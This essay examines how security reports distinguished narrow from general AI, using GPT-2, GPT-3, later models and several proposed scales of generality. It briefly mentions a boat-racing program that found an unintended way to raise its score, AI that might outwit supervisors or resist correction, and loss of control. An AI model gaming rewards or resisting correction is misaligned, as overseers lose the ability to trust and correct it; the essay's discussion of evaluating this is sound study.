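They also separated disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. How fast AI will improve is a factual question, and evidence can change people's minds about it. Whether a government owes more to people alive today than to future generations is a moral question that no survey of AI researchers can answer. A defense report that gives only a forecast addresses the factual question but also implies an unstated position on the moral one.

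### Signs for reopening the question

An analyst who leaves out a subject because it is distant can still name signs that it is getting closer. In a 2016 interview with *Wired*, Barack Obama said he thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon", so that a later generation could see it coming.

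The council asked researchers what such benchmarks might be and listed three kinds of answer. Some would look for a single system that succeeds at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that can do all the routine housecleaning a person can. Others would look for one method that works in a large area where engineers previously needed several. A third group expected progress on particular technical problems, most often transfer. For example, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or start writing poetry in Russian.

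The robot is a questionable milestone, because a machine could become very capable with language or science long before it could clean a bathroom. The other two were better choices because they describe how the council's own reasons for seeing a chasm could stop being true. One of those reasons was that each problem needed a separate method.

The council also said that the subcommittee that wrote the report should monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials, and that the government should follow progress in other countries. It said companies should keep the government informed, including about "the likelihood of milestones being reached soon", but recognized that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive.

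These were recommendations from an administration with about three months left in office, and they did not require any company to report anything. They also called for nothing beyond reporting, even if all three milestones were reached. The council did not say how many milestones would be enough to reconsider its position on superintelligence, or what the government should do then.

Even so, the council gave its successors a way to find out that it had been wrong. CNAS's primer named progress toward more general-purpose systems as "one key variable" in AI's future and called for more government spending on AI safety, but it listed no milestones and assigned nobody to watch for them. The Congressional Research Service repeated a forecast without including the signs that would show when it was out of date.

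## Which category do large language models belong to?

In 2016, researchers told the White House that general AI might be getting closer if a single method worked across a large area where engineers had previously needed several, or if systems could apply what they learned on one task to another. Both signs appeared within four years in large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. A trained model can do many tasks that a user describes in words.

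OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) were important early large language models. GPT-3 is hard to call narrow, since it could translate, do sums and answer trivia questions, but it was also far from matching people at every cognitive task. Security writers and expert panels continued to call all existing AI narrow.

### How one task becomes many

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), who built GPT-2, wanted to move away from what they called "narrow experts". In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, they suspected that AI systems were brittle largely because engineers trained each one on a single task with data from a single domain. The obvious remedy was to train one system on many tasks, but people would have to prepare a dataset for each. The two most ambitious attempts had reached 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and goal, and the team doubted that anyone could extend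 this approach much further.

They chose a single task that needs no labels, predicting the next word. The network reads the start of a passage and gives every possible next word a probability. AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021), a chapter by the Stanford project's second panel, gives the example "I really enjoyed reading your...", where "book" is a better guess than "bicycle". The passage itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to supply one. Training then adjusts the network's connections to make the right word more probable, much as it does for a program that tells apples from tomatoes. (In practice, the units are often pieces of words, called tokens.)

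The probability of a whole passage is the product of these predictions:

p(passage) = p(word 1) × p(word 2, given word 1) × p(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × ...

To give real text a high probability, the network has to predict well at every step, and the steps call for very different abilities. A good prediction takes arithmetic after "7 + 5 =", geography after "the capital of Peru is", and translation after a French sentence followed by "which means". Radford and colleagues found many incidental examples of translation in the web pages they had collected. In one, a man who hates the word "perfume" says he somewhat prefers the French "parfum".

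This is how the model can learn many tasks, but its output must also depend on which one a user wants. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of an output given an input, such as the label "tomato" given a picture. A system that does many tasks may have to produce different outputs from the same input, so it needs the probability of an output given both the input and the task. Some earlier researchers built the choice of task into the network's structure, but a user can also write the task in words. For example, an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French version can form one piece of text. A model given the instruction and the English sentence then translates the sentence by continuing the text correctly.

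There is also a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Text that demonstrates a task is part of text in general, so a model that predicted all text as well as possible would also do the demonstrated tasks as well as possible. This argument applies to a perfect model, and training may not produce anything close to one. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough network would learn the tasks because doing so improves its predictions, and they built GPT-2 to test this.

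### GPT-2

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the values that a network learns in training. Its training text came from about 8 million web pages linked in Reddit posts that met a minimum user rating. Radford and colleagues tested it, without further training, on eight datasets that measure how well a model predicts text, and it beat the previous records on seven.

Its results on other tasks were uneven. It scored 55 on a reading comprehension test, where people scored 89, and matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. But it often used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document. To get a summary, the team added "TL;DR:" after an article, as internet users do before summarizing a long text. The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random. Removing "TL;DR:" lowered the score by 6.4 points, so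 it did help tell the model what to do.

GPT-2 could translate some French into English, which surprised the team because they had removed pages in other languages from the training text. It translated badly, scoring 11.5, while the best system that learned without paired translations scored 33.5. It also answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Alec Radford, who had thought he was good at trivia, tried 100 of them under the same conditions and got 14 right.

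Radford and colleagues concluded that GPT-2's abilities without task-specific training were "still far from use-able" in practice. OpenAI nevertheless held back the full model at first. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It added that there might be malicious uses it could not yet anticipate.

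OpenAI had to decide whether a model was safe to release before anyone had chosen a use for it. This was an early case of a problem that the White House's product-by-product approach to regulation was not designed to handle. The company also suggested that governments start measuring the progress of such systems more systematically, 21 months before Congress read that all current AI was narrow.

### GPT-3

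Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept nearly the same design and made it over 100 times bigger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. The team tested it in three ways:

- **Zero-shot:** the model gets an instruction in ordinary language and no examples.
- **One-shot:** it gets an instruction and one example.
- **Few-shot:** it gets as many examples as fit into the text it can read at once, typically 10 to 100.

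The network's parameters stay the same in all three. The examples are part of the text that the model continues. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning, and it is very different from retraining a network on thousands of labelled pictures.

In one of their tests, LAMBADA, the task is to guess the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that it should end with that word, so a language model may give a sensible continuation that the test counts as wrong. The team therefore showed GPT-3 several short passages with a blank at the end, each followed by the missing word. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76% with no examples to 86%, because the examples made it clear that the answer was a single word. A single example lowered accuracy slightly. The smallest model in the study did much worse with the examples than without them, so using them seems to require a large model.

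The table gives GPT-3's scores on six tests, in percent. The last column shows the best earlier result, which in most cases came from a system with extra training for that test.

| Test | Task | No examples | One example | Several examples | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Guess the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
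| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | Answer more detailed factual questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| StoryCloze | Choose the right ending for a story | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the best ending for a story or instructions | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

GPT-3 scored lower than the specialist systems on four of these six tests, but each specialist was prepared for its own kind of task, while GPT-3 used the same parameters for all six. Average accuracy across 42 tests rose steadily with model size, and it rose faster when the model was given several examples. Brown and colleagues warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure.

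GPT-3 may have seen some of the test answers during training. Its developers had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They found that this made little difference on most tests, and they marked or left out the results it might have inflated. They also tried tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training text, such as unscrambling words or using a new word in a sentence after reading its definition once. GPT-3 showed some skill at these, but it struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one statement follows from another.

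GPT-3 could do many things, even though its training had one narrow goal. AlphaZero was the reverse. Its method was fairly general, but each trained version could play only one game.

### The dates

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), an annual survey of the field, noted that GPT-3 could perform tasks "it was not explicitly trained on". It dates GPT-3's unveiling to July 2020, but the paper was out in May. On either date, most of these statements came later:

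- **May 2020:** The Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organization, wrote in a publication on military AI that "Today's AI systems are narrow" and could do only specific tasks.
- **October 2020:** CNA published Ilachinski's paper, whose summary states that today's AI is "narrow AI" and performs well only on "well-defined, focused tasks".
- **November 2020:** The Congressional Research Service told Congress that all current AI systems were narrow.
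- **September 2021:** The second AI100 panel wrote that all of today's "state-of-the-art AI applications are examples of narrow AI".

Some of this was probably due to delay. The Stanley Center could hardly have taken account of a paper from the same month. The Congressional Research Service had been updating the same report since 2018 without changing its forecast about general AI, so it may not have reconsidered the sentence about narrow AI either.

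Delay doesn't explain the AI100 panel's statement, because the panel knew that language models could write "convincingly human-like text". It called transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, "a promising tool for creating more general AI systems", because they can handle many kinds of data and need little or no retraining for a new task. In the same sentence, it described their results as "state-of-the-art narrow AI performance". On this usage, a system can do any number of tasks and still be narrow, as long as people consider each task separately.

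Some members of the panel had already worked on papers or reports that separated narrow from general AI. Michael Horowitz had limited his own 2018 paper to narrow AI, and Terah Lyons had been executive secretary of the White House subcommittee that described the "chasm" in 2016.

Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, used the word "narrow" in a similar way. In *From So Simple a Beginning*, Shadbolt (2022) wrote that GPT-3 could be adapted to "a wide range of tasks" and also described AI systems as "singular task-achieving architectures, often termed narrow AI". Both statements can be true only if "narrow" does not mean limited to one task.

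### Four definitions, two models

The test below applies four definitions from the government and think-tank reports to GPT-3 and to a leading model of late 2026. The leading models of late 2026 accept pictures as well as text and can use other software. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved open problems in mathematics.

The White House's National Science and Technology Council defined narrow AI as addressing "specific application areas", such as language translation. GPT-3 could translate, but it also did arithmetic, answered trivia questions and completed stories. It didn't need a problem-specific algorithm for each task, and the need for such algorithms was the council's technical reason for seeing a chasm between narrow and general AI. The council's definition of general AI required a system to be at least as advanced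 as a person across "the full range of cognitive tasks", and GPT-3 fell short of that. On HellaSwag, for example, it scored 79% and people scored 96%.

A late-2026 model is even harder to call narrow. Whether it is general by this definition is unproven, because nobody has tested a model on every cognitive task. A single task at which people do better would disqualify it, so a machine could transform warfare without counting as general.

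JASON describes AI as "oriented around specific tasks" and says AGI research aims at machines that can perform "any task that a human might do". GPT-3 meets neither description. A late-2026 language model doesn't either, since people also do physical work, such as changing a tire, that a model cannot do without a robot. Elsewhere JASON quotes a definition of AGI that covers only intellectual tasks, which gives about the same result as the White House's definition. JASON also mentions the ability to sustain "long-term goals and intent". GPT-3 lacked this ability. Newer models can pursue a goal through a long series of steps, but a person has usually set that goal.

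**The Congressional Research Service.** The Congressional Research Service defined narrow AI as algorithms for "specific problem sets", such as game playing and navigation, and general AI as human-level intelligence across "a broad range of tasks". GPT-3 had the range but mostly not the level. (The level depends on the human. With several examples, GPT-3 answered 30% of the kind of trivia questions on which Radford had managed 14%.)

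A late-2026 model meets this definition of general AI. It performs at least as well as most people in programming, mathematics, translation and many kinds of writing, which is a broad range in the ordinary sense. In 2020 Congress read that AI of this kind was "many decades" away, but it arrived about six years later.

CNAS describes a narrow system's expertise as "confined to a single domain" and says a general system could apply its expertise "more broadly". This sets a much lower standard for general AI because it doesn't mention human performance. GPT-3 arguably met it in 2020. GPT-3 would still be narrow if all text counted as a single domain, but then medicine, law and military planning would belong to the same domain whenever people wrote about them, and the word "domain" would exclude very little. A late-2026 model could at least take the phone call in CNAS's example of an ordinary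 morning.

| Definition | GPT-3: narrow? | GPT-3: general? | Late-2026 model: narrow? | Late-2026 model: general? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2016 | No | No | No | Unproven |
| JASON, 2017 | No | No | No | No, if physical tasks count |
| CNAS, 2018 | Only if all text is one domain | Arguably yes | No | Yes |
| Congressional Research Service, 2020 | No | No | No | Yes |

GPT-3 was neither narrow nor general under three of the four definitions, and arguably already general under the fourth. None of the four supports the Congressional Research Service's statement that every AI system in late 2020 was narrow, including the definition that the Service itself gave one sentence earlier.

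Writers in 2020 and 2021 seem to have called a system narrow if it was not yet as good as a person. This changed the word's meaning. In 2016, "narrow" meant that a system was limited to its task and that engineers would have to build another one for the next task, which was useful for a defense planner to know. By 2021 the word could apply to a system that took on new tasks when somebody typed a request, so a reader who relied on the old meaning would have misjudged what the system could do.

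### The tip bag

JASON had come close to predicting this difficulty in its 2017 report, which includes a photograph of a street scene where one person, C, is playing an accordion. Computer vision could already outline person A, estimate person B's posture, recognize that C was playing the instrument, and reconstruct a partly hidden bench. JASON then asked, "Will person B put some money into Person C's tip bag?"

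No machine of the time could answer or discuss that question. Answering it requires knowing what street musicians do, why people give them money, and how someone about to do so tends to look and move. JASON offered it as an example of an ability that people might think requires general intelligence, but added that it was "by no means impossible" for deep learning if a future data set captured a large enough range of human activities.

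JASON did not describe the data set in any detail, but a large part of it turned out to exist already, as text that people had written for each other. People who write about their lives mention buskers, spare change and awkwardness, so web pages contain information about tipping even though nobody wrote them to teach machines about it. GPT-3 could not process the photograph, although a user could describe it in words. The leading models of late 2026 can take the photograph itself as input and discuss whether B seems to be paying attention or reaching for a wallet. Neither a model nor a person can determine from the picture what B will do next.

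JASON was therefore right about the route, although its recommendations did not reflect the possibility. It had considered the fastest-moving areas of AI separate from AGI, but one of them, deep learning, produced the ability that JASON had used to distinguish the two.

### Still narrow, already general, or something else

The definitions in the security reports concern what a system can do, not the goal its makers used in training. Some people still call language models narrow because they only predict text, but that describes how engineers first train them. A person who worked entirely by letter would also produce only text, and the letters could contain legal advice, a mathematical proof or a battle plan.

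A better argument for calling large language models "narrow" is that they may not learn new tasks from examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a task from the examples in its prompt or only recognized one from its training data. If it only recognized tasks, it was more like an enormous collection of narrow skills than a flexible mind. Its success with newly defined words suggests some flexibility but isn't conclusive, because the training text contains plenty of definitions followed by examples.

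For security purposes, a large enough collection of narrow skills could matter as much as a flexible mind. Drexler made a similar point about combinations of narrow services in 2019. The collection and the flexible mind would perform differently in situations unlike anything in the training text. War produces many such situations, so a planner would still have reason to worry that a system with very broad skills is brittle.

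Goertzel considered a system narrow if a human had to reprogram it when its task changed slightly. GPT-3 was not narrow by this test, since a user could change the task by typing a different request. Yet Goertzel argued in 2023 that incrementally improving language models was not a viable way to reach human-level AGI. These views are compatible, because a system that is not narrow may still not lead to general AI.

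Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, one of the researchers who had briefed JASON seven years earlier, took the opposite position in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They argued that the leading language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, because they could handle a wide range of topics, tasks and languages, and follow instructions for tasks that nobody had trained them to do. They accepted that the models had many flaws, and compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but is now recognized as a general-purpose machine.

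The comparison works if "general" refers only to breadth, as it does in the CNAS primer, but not under the White House's definition, which also requires human-level performance. Much of this dispute is therefore about what the word means, and both sides could agree on every test result. The distinction between breadth and performance still matters, because a machine that does a thousand things unreliably needs different handling from one that does them all well.

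Shadbolt's standard for general intelligence required more than breadth or performance. He thought AI systems lacked goals of their own, self-awareness and any real presence in the physical world, and he expected no AI to have a reasonable claim to general intelligence in the foreseeable future. These may be good criteria for a humanlike mind, but they are less useful for deciding what a defense report should cover. Gubrud's original definition explicitly did not require consciousness, and a machine without its own goals can still carry out the goals of the people who use it.

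Lacking a body limits what a model can do, and so does the way it learns. The AI100 panel listed continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills without losing old ones, among the things a more general system would need. In-context learning avoids catastrophic forgetting because it doesn't change the network, but for the same reason GPT-3 kept nothing it had learned once the examples were gone. It could not improve over months of work, as a person does in a new job. Developers have since given models stored notes to consult, which helps with facts more than with skills.

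The panel also thought that AI remained "very far from human abilities" in common sense, such as understanding causes and seeing analogies. That judgment has held up less well, since programming and mathematical research involve a good deal of both. But people who follow the technology closely still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Early in 2026, some leaders of AI companies thought it was still one to four years away, even though they had commercial reasons to say they had already built it.

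The other option is to give these systems their own category. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. The definition doesn't mention human abilities, so GPT-3 fits it regardless of how close the model is to a person. The category also draws attention to the risk that everything built on a model may inherit its flaws, which is easy to miss when analysts consider each application separately. A military that used one model to manage personnel records, search drone video and help plan operations could find the same weakness in all three.

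But a planner can learn little from the term about how capable a system is. Shadbolt applies it to both GPT-3 and BERT, a much smaller language model that Google researchers published in 2018, and it would also apply to a model that could outwit the people supervising it.

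## Can generality be measured by degree?

"Narrow" and "general" sound like opposite ends of one scale, but security writers used them for at least four different properties of a system:

1. how many tasks it can do;
2. how well it does them;
3. how readily it learns new ones;
4. whether it pursues goals of its own.

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, so an employer learns something useful from hearing that a person is "bright". But engineers can give a machine one of the four properties without the rest, for example by training it on a single task until it excels.

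| System | Tasks | Performance | Learning new tasks | Goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | One | Beat the world champion | Needed new programming | None |
| CNAS's boat-racing program | One | High score, but didn't finish the course | Needed new training | Found an unintended way to raise a score that people chose |
| GPT-3 | Many | Mostly below people | Used examples in the prompt but kept nothing | None |
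| A leading model of late 2026 | Many | Often at or above expert level | Fast within a session | Pursues long tasks, usually ones that people set |

In 2020 the Congressional Research Service used a single label, "narrow", which obscured the differences between Deep Blue and GPT-3. The label "general" can obscure just as much. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had given a definition of AGI or a test for it.

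### Every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and expresses that definition as a formula.

They describe any task as an exchange in which an agent acts and an environment sends back an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. If the guess is right, the agent gets both coins. With fair coins it should always guess one, which wins half the rounds. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, and an agent that keeps count will learn to guess two.

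The formula adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in E

- **π** (pi) is the agent.
- **μ** (mu) is one environment.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
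- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- **Σ** means "add up", and **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The set E contains infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all the same weight. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58.

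Suppose only two environments existed: the game with biased coins, at 10 bits, and chess, at 20. (Both would really need more bits.) Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. An agent that counts heads might earn 0.8 in the coin game and nothing at chess, for a score of about 0.0008. Deep Blue might earn 1 at chess and nothing in the coin game, for about 0.000001. By this measure, the agent that counts heads is about 800 times as intelligent as Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter also rank Deep Blue below a simple program that records which actions have earned rewards.

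Nobody can calculate an agent's actual score, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test from the formula is "not straightforward". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. The weighting is particularly awkward for defense, because an air defense network or a crisis between nuclear powers would count for almost nothing due to its complexity. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

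### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet doubted that a single absolute scale made sense and argued that people are specialists too. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and hopeless in four. In his view, general intelligence is "not a binary property" but a matter of degree within a chosen range of tasks, and the sensible range is what people can do.

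Chollet also separated skill from intelligence. Developers can "buy" as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying endless practice, so a high score may show only how much they spent. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns what it has into new skills:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ P × GD / (priors + experience)]

Here ω is the value people place on the task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. P is the probability of each course of training that gets the system to that level, and Σ sums over these courses. GD, the generalization difficulty, runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the simplest program that did perfectly in training also passes the test, and it rises as passing requires more that the system did not get from training or built-in knowledge. "Priors" are the share of the solution that the system had at the start, and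 "experience" is the relevant new information it received while learning. A learner that needs 100 rounds to master a game has used more experience than one that needs 10.

If a task has a difficulty of 0.5 and ω, θ and P are all 1, a system whose priors and experience add up to 0.25 scores 2. A system that needs a total of 1 to reach the same skill scores 0.5.

This makes AlphaZero easier to classify. For Chollet, each trained version has only skill, and any intelligence belongs to the process that produced it. That process relied on practice games it could generate without limit.

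Chollet's formula can't be calculated exactly either, because it also depends on shortest programs. He therefore made a set of puzzles that assume only the knowledge he thinks people are born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. The latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A system has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

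*Tycho* (2026) reports that leading models scored 0.51% when the games came out on March 25, 2026. By November 22, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard setup, 81.2%. The results in between show how far skill and learning can diverge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

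Part of the trouble was memory. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that the score tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long sessions. That model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when it also kept its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

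To judge how well a rival's system learns, an analyst would therefore need to know about both the model and the software around it. Cost also matters, because *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on Chollet's puzzles differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Performance on a game that takes an afternoon is also weak evidence of how well a system would learn a job over months.

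### A grid of breadth and performance

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) keeps the labels "narrow" and "general" but rates performance separately, on five levels. The team worked at Google DeepMind and included Legg. The table adds GPT-3 and a leading model of late 2026 to the original grid.

| Level | Compared with people | Narrow | General |
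|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT in 2023; GPT-3, at best |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | A leading model of late 2026, probably at least here |
| 3. Expert | In the top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | |
| 4. Exceptional | In the top 1% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | Superintelligence |

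A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it may do much better on some. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT competent at short essays and simple programming but only "emerging" (Level 1) at most other tasks. GPT-3 was earlier and weaker, so Level 1 is generous for it. The leading models of late 2026 are at expert level or beyond in programming and mathematics. They probably match the median skilled adult on most other desk work, which would put them at Level 2 or higher.

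A system's place on the grid can only be judged as probable, because the team did not propose a set of tasks or specify how many a system must pass. The grid also does not cover reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave models 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and close variants. A highly capable system can thus still fail at something a child could do, which is a milder form of the old problem of brittleness.

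The grid also shows how widely definitions of AGI differ. Morris and colleagues assign Level 1 to the view that the models of 2023 were already AGI, and Level 4 to OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work.

The grid still has only two values for breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticized it for this. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed five levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. These levels would show a system spreading from one domain to several, a change security writers had no way to record.

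Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on another scale. At Level 0 a person does everything. At Levels 1 to 4, AI serves in turn as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert that leads the work, and at Level 5 it acts alone. A more capable system makes higher levels possible, but its owners can choose a lower one. The scale helps people decide how to use a system, but it measures the role they give it, not whether it has goals of its own. In defining Level 5, Morris and colleagues even assume that the system acts as people intend without constant supervision, although they list misalignment among that level's risks.

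### Ten abilities and one score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They based their list of tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which groups mental abilities according to which test results rise and fall together. They left out physical abilities and senses such as touch and smell, and gave each of the remaining ten abilities 10 points.

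| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, so it could pass an exam but not learn from a year on the job. With equal weights, a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store new memories.

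No scores seem to have been published for any 2026 model. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used their original figures in November. New scores would be of limited use because the scale stops at the level of an educated adult. The mathematics section ends with calculus, so a model that solves famous open problems would get the same 10 points as GPT-5.

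The team deliberately measures what educated people commonly know, not specialist skills. This is a serious limitation for security, because a model's ability to break into computer networks or design a pathogen could grow enormously without changing its score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that researchers must still use judgment to choose the weights, adapt human tests to machines and decide how to add up the results. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that earlier measures of progress toward AGI lacked robust comparisons with people and missed parts of human cognition.

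### Asking about effects instead

The term "transformative AI" avoids defining generality. It usually refers to AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, as METR explains. (Michael Horowitz used it differently in 2018, for systems between narrow AI and superintelligence.) Some definitions of AGI also depend on effects, such as 10% annual growth in the world economy. Definitions based on effects apply whether the change comes from one broad system or thousands of narrow ones, so Drexler's comprehensive services would count.

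The drawback is that effects come late, because they depend on laws, customers and how quickly organizations change. Morris and colleagues therefore wanted to define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. A military could have a decisive new capability in a laboratory while the economy grows at its usual rate. A single catastrophe could also happen without changes on the scale of an industrial revolution. METR points out that biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could become risks, to a lesser degree, before AGI exists.

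Other critics would stop organizing research around AGI altogether. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, including an "illusion of consensus" and the presumption that goals for AI are value-neutral. They want researchers to set specific goals, accept that there are many worthwhile ones, and include more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

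Defense writers certainly fell into the first trap. The Congressional Research Service wrote that experts "generally agree" on when general AI will arrive, though those experts did not agree on what it was. The advice to set specific goals is good for policy too, since an official learns much more from "a model that can find and exploit flaws in power grid software" than from "AGI". But a list of specific abilities covers only what its writers thought of. OpenAI held back GPT-2 partly because it might have malicious uses nobody had anticipated, and a broad system has more of those than a narrow one. Policy therefore needs some measure of breadth, even if researchers give up AGI as a goal.

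### Choosing a scale for a decision

The grid by Morris and colleagues is the most useful of these scales for deciding what a report should cover and when to reconsider, though it would be better with more than two grades of breadth. An analyst using it in 2020 would have had to classify GPT-3, most obviously at the bottom of the "general" column. That entry would have given Congress more information than a statement that all current AI was narrow, and the analyst could have updated it each year. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one number, can show how fast models are improving, but not which abilities are improving.

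Someone deciding whether to release a model, or how closely to guard it, needs results for particular dangerous skills. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system acquires skills matters, since strong chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning "may be a dangerous combination". An overall level or a score out of 100 would conceal exactly that. (Some lawmakers have used the computing power that goes into training as a rough substitute, because developers can count it in advance.)

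A commander choosing a battlefield system should care more about learning and reliability. Chollet's approach is the right one for this, but the tests would have to use unfamiliar military conditions, repeat each task many times, and give the system the same memory and software it will have in the field. The concept of transformative AI suits people who plan budgets and forces decades ahead, because they need to imagine a different economy as well as better machines.

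None of these scales measures how likely people are to lose control of a system. Legg and Hutter's agent always pursues the reward it receives, and Chollet explicitly declined to model why a system would pursue its goal. A high level on the grid suggests that a system might be able to resist correction, but doesn't show whether it would try. To find out, evaluators have to put the system in situations where obeying people conflicts with finishing its task, and watch what it does.

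## What happened to rules written for task-specific systems?

In February 2020, three months before the GPT-3 paper came out, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. A panel of outside advisers, the Defense Innovation Board, had spent 15 months on them. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, military AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, in and out of combat.

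The principle on reliability requires AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to undergo testing "within those defined uses" for as long as they are in service. None of the principles contain the word "narrow", but this one more or less depends on systems being narrow. Testers have to know what a system is for before they test it, which was easy when engineers built each system for one task.

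The governability principle has stayed more relevant. It requires engineers to build in the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behavior. That makes sense for both a fruit-sorting program and a superintelligence, although it would be much harder to achieve for the latter.

### Testing a classifier and testing a language model

Suppose the Army wants a program that sorts the vehicles in drone pictures into tanks, trucks, cars and "other". Testers collect 10,000 pictures from the places where the drones will fly, label them, and compare the labels with the program's answers. If the program gets 400 wrong, its error rate is 4%, and the testers can use basic statistics to estimate that the true rate for such pictures is between about 3.6% and 4.4%. They can also check whether the pictures cover all 72 combinations of six kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather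 and three times of day. Collecting 200 pictures of each combination, or 14,400 in total, is tedious but feasible.

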